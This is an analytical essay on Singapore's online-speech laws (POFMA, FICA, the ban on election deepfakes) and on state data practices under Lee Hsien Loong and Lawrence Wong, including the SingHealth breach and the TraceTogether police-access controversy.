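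Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies, who also wrote a chapter for the 2026 book on Lee, gave Goh a fairly sympathetic reading of this pattern. She said that online sentiment had supported the pandemic orders, which aimed to prevent panic. She also said that falsehoods appear in many parts of the internet, but that the government generally acts against prominent politicians and activists because it recognises their influence. Critics could accept this description in full, because in a country with one dominant party, a law used mainly against influential speakers will often be used against the opposition.

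Public complaints have led to few directions. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that the POFMA Office had received 1,276 reports of possible falsehoods through its online form since 2021, and counted nine related directions. Many of the reports may have been mistaken or trivial, but the gap suggests that ministers mostly use the law on matters they notice themselves.

The argument for giving this power to ministers instead of judges is that ministers can act faster. In April 2020 the government responded on the same day to a claim that it was hiding Covid-19 cases. The most common delay in Goh's data was one day, but the average was a little over six. The opposition Workers' Party wants courts to approve orders in advance, and a judge could plausibly do that within six days. France's 2018 law on election falsehoods gives a judge 48 hours to decide. Defenders of POFMA are right that other democracies,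 including Germany, have legislated too, but the German law of 2017 required platforms to remove content that was already illegal, and neither Germany nor France let any minister decide what was false.

### Foreign interference

FICA, the foreign interference law passed in October 2021, applies to messages based on who is behind them, even if the messages are true. If the home affairs minister suspects that someone is acting online for a foreign government, organisation or individual, and believes that intervening is in the public interest, the minister can order platforms to hand over information or to block content and accounts. Political parties, MPs and candidates must report foreign donations and links, and the government can designate other people as "politically significant" and place similar duties on them.

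Appeals against the online orders go to a tribunal headed by a judge, and the ordinary courts can examine only whether the government followed the correct procedure. The government defends this by saying that the evidence may be secret intelligence. Critics reply that almost any journalist or academic has foreign contacts, and that a person under suspicion may never see the case against them.

Critics have so far found less evidence for their case in FICA than in POFMA. The government first designated an individual under FICA, the businessman Philip Chan, in February 2024. In July, two months after Lee stepped down, it ordered platforms to block 95 accounts linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese tycoon. Neither case involved a domestic critic of the government.

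### Stricter laws, bolder speech

The fullest critical account of Lee's record on online speech is Cherian George's chapter in the 2026 book. George, a professor of media and politics at Hong Kong Baptist University, published half of the chapter on the website AcademiaSG. He argues that Goh Chok Tong's government promised in the 1990s to regulate the internet with a "light touch" and kept that promise for more than a decade, but that Lee's government had abandoned even the phrase by the middle of his tenure. In 2011 the authorities declared The Online Citizen a political association, which restricted its fundraising. In 2013 the blogger Alex Au took down a post and apologised after Lee threatened to sue.

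George gives two practical reasons. Online dissent had become far more powerful, with half the population on Facebook by 2011. Censorship also did little damage to Singapore's reputation by the 2010s, when governments everywhere were worrying about disinformation, whereas in the 1990s the country had needed to show investors that it welcomed new technology. This explanation makes the defence that other states also legislated less flattering to the government. It also helps to explain why a government that kept its AI rules voluntary wrote binding ones for speech.

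George's sharpest criticism is that POFMA is one-sided. Only ministers can trigger its main powers, so an opposition politician or activist has no equivalent remedy when the government makes a false statement. The government also did not adopt the 2018 committee's recommendation that the public be able to see who paid for any digital advertisement, how much they spent and whom they targeted. The act lists disclosure about paid political content among its purposes, but he objects that it lets the government obtain data about other people's online activity while shielding its own from public scrutiny. The official arguments about corrections and appeals do not address this objection.

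George writes, however, that by 2024 it was unremarkable for Singaporeans to criticise a minister's slip or an unpopular policy under their own names, which would have been unimaginable in an earlier age. He regards POFMA partly as a sign of weakness, since the older system had relied on a few editors who censored themselves. This largely settles the disagreement between Jom and the Deccan Herald, because legal limits on speech tightened under Lee even as more people became willing to speak. Lee can take some credit for tolerating much of this, though George gives more credit to social media.

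Lee's best-known defence was to tell the BBC in 2017 that Singapore had no "great wall of the internet". He said this two years before POFMA, so it does not address complaints about correction notices. It still answers the charge that Singapore cuts its people off from foreign news as China does, because five blocking orders in almost seven years are nothing like a national filter. But the orders now cover publications about politics. In January 2025 the government ordered a block on East Asia Forum after it failed to post a correction on an essay titled "Singapore's new prime minister entangled in old politics". MDDI said it would lift the block if the site complied. In November, MDDI announced a similar block on the news site MalaysiaNow.

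### Online laws under Wong

Wong's government has kept Lee's laws and added others. In October 2024 Parliament banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during election periods. The ban covers online election advertising that uses digital manipulation to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not, whether the fake is flattering or hostile. Candidates can ask the returning officer, who runs the election, to act, and the officer can order people and platforms to remove the material.

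This is stricter than a correction direction because the content is taken down. It is also fairer on the point George raised, since an opposition candidate can use it on the same terms as a minister. But the protection covers only fabricated images, video and sound during a campaign, not false claims in ordinary speeches or press releases.

Other additions deal with harm to private individuals. A law passed in November 2025 provides for a commission that can order relief for victims of online abuse, such as harassment and the sharing of intimate images. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reports on rules meant to keep scam advertisements off Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which accounted for about 30% of scam cases in 2025. Few of Lee's critics would object to these aims.

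The government's approach to political disputes has hardly changed, and in some ways it has become harsher. Ministers issued correction directions more slowly in the two years after June 2024 than before, though the earlier figures include the pandemic. Over the same two years, the total number of targeted correction directions, which are sent to platforms, almost doubled from 20. In March 2026 the government ordered The Online Citizen to print a correction in The Straits Times at the site's own expense, the first time it had used this power. MDDI (2026) justified the order by citing the 24 correction directions the site had received, and argued that falsehoods also spread offline among people who never saw the original.

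CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026), published by a campaign group that wants POFMA repealed, describes charges brought that same spring as the first criminal charges under the act. Prosecutors charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo in March over TikTok videos, and in April they charged Kokila Annamalai with failing to comply with a correction direction on posts about a death row prisoner. Annamalai had spoken at the 2024 May Day rally that the Deccan Herald's reporter described as unimaginable in Singapore a few decades earlier.

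## Surveillance and personal data: how far the state was trusted

Chua Mui Hoong's profile of Lee, in the Straits Times special led by Tan, discussed data security only in terms of the 2018 SingHealth breach and Lee's dutiful refusal to keep his own medical file on paper. The hackers took patients' personal details, along with medication data on 160,000 people. Lee wrote on Facebook that they had targeted his own medication data "specifically and repeatedly", perhaps hoping for "some dark state secret". He had turned down SingHealth's offer of a paper file because digital records would help his doctors.

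The story reflects well on Lee. Chua did not discuss how the hackers got in, and that part is less flattering to the public health system.

### What the SingHealth inquiry found

An official committee of inquiry into the SingHealth cyber attack heard 37 witnesses over 22 days. S. Iswaran, then communications minister, presented its findings to Parliament in MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The attacker was skilled, well resourced and of a type usually linked to a state, but the committee concluded that the attacker's success "was not inevitable". Staff at IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's computer systems, lacked the training to understand what they were seeing. Some of those responsible for security failed to act on clear signs of an attack in progress. SingHealth's managers depended wholly on IHiS and could not judge the risks for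 themselves.

Irene Tham (2019), in *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings*, listed embarrassing lapses: staff fell for phishing emails, administrator passwords were weak, and a software patch that could have stopped the hackers had not been installed. *SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, found "a culture of complacency" at both organisations.

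The government accepted all 16 of the committee's recommendations. After discovering the attack, it had already paused new government systems for two weeks, and it sped up a cybersecurity law that requires operators of essential systems to report incidents and conduct audits. It also invited outside hackers to look for faults in five government websites and systems, much as Lee had wished for in 2017. The Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the privacy law for companies, fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its largest penalties up to then. Iswaran said the government knew who the attacker was but would not comment further, citing national security.

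### Separate rules for public agencies

The commission could impose those fines because SingHealth and IHiS are companies. The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 does not apply to public agencies, so a ministry that lost the same records would not have faced a fine under it.

A month after the inquiry reported, Sylvia Lim, a Workers' Party MP, asked whether the government would end this exemption. MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on public agencies' exemption from PDPA* (2019) replied that citizens expect agencies to work together, but nobody expects that of competing companies. For example, an officer assessing a request for financial help can use other agencies' data without asking the applicant for more documents. Singpass and the other Smart Nation services depend on the same kind of sharing.

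Government agencies handle personal data under internal instruction manuals, which have covered it since 2001, and under the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018. The act lets ministers direct agencies to share data for seven purposes, including efficiency, better planning and "a whole-of-government approach". These purposes are broad enough to cover most of what a government does. An official who misuses data can be fined up to S$5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both.

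The ministry said in *MCI’s response to PQs on HSA data leak* that these standards are "comparable if not higher" than those for companies. They may well be, and the prison term deters officials from looking through records out of curiosity. But the manuals are the government's own rules and the act's penalties apply to individual officials, so neither gives an outside regulator the power over a ministry that the commission had over SingHealth.

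### TraceTogether and the police

In a broadcast in April 2020, Lee warned that contact tracing would raise "some privacy concerns". He said people would have to weigh these against the benefits of leaving lockdown and staying open safely.

The TraceTogether app's design kept those concerns fairly small, as Balakrishnan (2020) explained to Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme*. Phones running the app detected each other over Bluetooth, and each kept an encrypted record of which other phones had been close by, but not where. The app deleted records after 25 days. If a user caught Covid-19, the record went to the health ministry, whose tracers used it to find people who needed to quarantine.

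The app worked poorly on iPhones, which suspended Bluetooth scanning when it was in the background, and not everyone had a smartphone. The government therefore added a token, a small device that did the same job. According to MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020), the token had no satellite positioning or internet connection, so nobody could read its data without having the device. The government also published the app's source code, which developers around the world helped to improve, according to Fortune (2021).

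Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, told Parliament on 5 June 2020 that the data "is only used for contact tracing". Three days later, at a press conference, he said it was "purely for contact tracing, period".

This was wrong, because Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and it had no exception for TraceTogether. Encryption and automatic deletion offered no protection against an order to hand over the phone. On 4 January 2021 Christopher de Souza, a PAP member of parliament, asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

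Balakrishnan returned to Parliament the next day. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said, referring to the Criminal Procedure Code (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). He pointed out that the same power covered phone and banking records, and argued that it would be unreasonable to deny the police some data when lives were at risk. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, promised that the police would ask for the data only in very serious cases, but conceded that this limit was "not in the legislation" (Hariz Baharudin, 2021, *Police will restrict use of TraceTogether data to 'very serious offences'*).

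The minister's mistake is believable, but the delay in correcting it is harder to excuse. Mothership (2021) reported the timeline Balakrishnan later gave Parliament. In late October 2020, a member of the public asked him whether police could use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that police could, and had already requested it once. He then spent weeks discussing with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data, and said he had always meant to report the result to Parliament. De Souza submitted his question in early December.

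During those weeks the government was urging people to join, having announced in November that the next stage of reopening would depend on 70% of the population signing up. Take-up rose from about 50% in early December to 78% by 5 January, so more than a quarter of the population joined when the minister knew his assurance was false but the public did not. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that some people suspected the government of holding the information back until it reached the target (Singh, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*). The timeline does not prove this, and a cabinet argument over changing the law would also explain the delay.

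### The law of February 2021

On 8 January the government stated: "We acknowledge our error". Less than a month later it put a bill through Parliament under an urgent procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) set out the rules. Agencies could use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, except in investigations and trials for seven categories of serious offence:

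- using or possessing explosives, firearms or other dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escaping from custody, where the escapee is likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

The limits overrode every other law. An official who broke them risked a fine of up to S$20,000 and two years in prison, and agencies had to delete the data after the pandemic.

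The Workers' Party voted for the bill, although Singh would have preferred to keep the original promise. He reasoned that the bill gave people more privacy, because section 20 had set no such limits. The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed it, and its MP Leong Mun Wai urged the government to keep its word, as Fan (2021) reported in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*.

Control over access stayed inside the government. Desmond Tan, closing the debate in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), said that an officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request, though the code required only a sergeant, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it. Balakrishnan said that an official under the Government Data Office would investigate complaints of misuse. Singh had asked for a neutral commissioner or ombudsman to oversee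 such powers, and a sociologist, Tan Ern Ser, had suggested a committee of public figures. The government adopted neither idea, and the executive kept the first decision, as it did with correction orders under POFMA.

Tan also disclosed that the police had asked for the data once, over a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The government later deleted the contact-tracing data, as it had promised, except for some connected with that case. ZDNET's *Singapore removes personal data collected for COVID-19 contact tracing* reported that the police would keep this data indefinitely in case someone challenged the conviction or sentence. It is unclear what they had to keep if the request produced nothing useful, though the data may have come from someone other than the suspect.

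### Did the public lose trust?

Critics objected to TraceTogether in 2021, three years before Lee stepped down. Eugene Tan, a law professor, told The Straits Times that the apparent backtracking "clearly undermines" the government's credibility. Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher at RSIS, said citizens felt "baited and switched" (RSIS, 2021, *Coronavirus*). Other lawyers disagreed. Gilbert Leong saw no backtracking and thought it impractical for the government to explain how every existing law might affect each new service.

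The argument resumed in January 2026, when Parliament debated a bill on sharing government data. Tiong (2026), a Workers' Party MP, cited TraceTogether in *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill* as a warning that trust in a data system is hard to rebuild. Lau (2026), the minister replying to him, said in *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau* that the government had come to Parliament, explained itself and changed the law. "So the system worked as it should," she said, adding that Singaporeans had kept using TraceTogether.

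She was right about use:

| Date | Take-up | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | 1.5 million downloads | Balakrishnan assures Parliament about the data |
| Early December 2020 | About 50% of the population | Reopening depends on reaching 70% |
| 5 January 2021 | 78% | The day after the disclosure |
| 1 February 2021 | More than 80% | The government brings its bill to Parliament |
| 30 April 2021 | About 92% of people over six | The law has been in force for two months |

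In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their TraceTogether data and 390,000 joined the programme. By the end of April 2021, only 1,155 people had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021). *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) put the total at about 5,900 by April 2022, roughly one user in 800.

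Users did not leave the app en masse, but they had strong reasons to stay whatever they thought of the minister. They wanted to avoid infection, and the government had tied reopening to the number of sign-ups. Registered users could also avoid being recorded. Singh mentioned people who opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth, and he asked whether the government could count them. An Agence France-Presse report in the Manila Bulletin, *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021), attributed part of the earlier rise in take-up to the government's assurances. So some of the adoption that Lau took as a sign of trust rested on a promise that turned out to be false.

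Surveys distinguish confidence in the government's competence from concern about privacy, while the take-up figures combine the two. Tan quotes a survey by Pew, an American research organisation, from early 2022, a year after the disclosure, in which 88% of Singaporean respondents thought the country had handled the pandemic well. The affair had evidently not ruined the government's reputation for competence. On privacy, Singh cited a survey that the Institute of Policy Studies published in May 2020, near the height of the emergency, in which 87% accepted strict surveillance of people in quarantine but only 49% accepted the tracking of their phone data without consent. He also cited a 2016 report by the consultancy KPMG, in which 32% of Singaporeans were extremely concerned about how organisations used their personal data.

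The two privacy surveys came before January 2021, and Pew's question was about performance, not honesty, so none of them can show whether the disclosure changed anyone's mind. People may also give pollsters safe answers because public criticism can have legal consequences in Singapore, which would inflate approval of the government more than worry about privacy. The worry is therefore the more reliable finding. About half the respondents in 2020 did not endorse phone tracking even with a pandemic to justify it, so fear did not stop them from withholding support on that subject. But it is easier to answer frankly about a hypothetical policy than about whether a minister told the truth.

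Lau's account is weakest on timing. The government did answer openly in Parliament, but in response to an MP's question and more than two months after the minister had learned of the problem. The critics are right that no independent body controlled police access to the data, but their case is weaker when they describe the February law as an extension of police power. Joseph Cannataci, a United Nations expert on privacy, cited the programme as an example of "surveillance creep" in 2021. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore’s reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021), Singapore's ambassador correctly replied that the law had narrowed an existing power, and added that the government published figures on police requests every six months.

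Lee left his ministers to do most of the explaining about TraceTogether, but he was partly responsible for it. Balakrishnan and Teo gave their written answers on it "for the Prime Minister" because Lee had moved the Smart Nation group into his own office in 2017. Admirers who credit that move with improving Singpass should attribute TraceTogether to it too.

### Cameras and data sharing after TraceTogether

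The February 2021 law protected only contact-tracing data, and Balakrishnan told Parliament that it was not meant as a precedent. Section 20 still applied to all other data. In January, the independent newsletter We, The Citizens had pointed out that TraceTogether was a small part of what the state could look up, and mentioned surveillance cameras. Shanmugam said in August 2021 that the police had almost 90,000 cameras and planned to have more than 200,000 by 2030. People could avoid TraceTogether by leaving their token at home, but they had no way to opt out of cameras in public places. In February 2021, Singh had complained that the government's accounts showed spending on a third and fourth generation of the police camera network, when the mainstream press had discussed only the first two. He also found facial recognition and behavioural analytics in use at a children's home.

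Wong's government has since widened data sharing. The bill that Tiong and Lau debated passed on 12 January 2026 and extends the 2018 act to partners outside government, such as charities that look after older people. According to MDDI's *Amendments To Public Sector (Governance) Act To Better Serve Singaporeans* (2026), the sharing must serve one of the seven existing purposes, a minister or a delegate must authorise it, and a contract must bind the partner to security rules. Unlike ministries, partners also remain subject to the Personal Data Protection Act and its fines. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners noted at the end of January that the changes had no start date yet.

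Tiong supported the bill but asked for a public register of who receives data and why, like one in Australia, and for a formal review within five years. Lau answered that a detailed list could be difficult to keep because agencies work with many partners, often at short notice, and that the government would look at the idea again once it had more experience. She also ruled out letting individuals opt out, because gaps in the data would make planning worse. Keeping a register would take little work compared with the data sharing itself, and it would have dealt with the actual failure of 2020, when people could not find out who could see their data.
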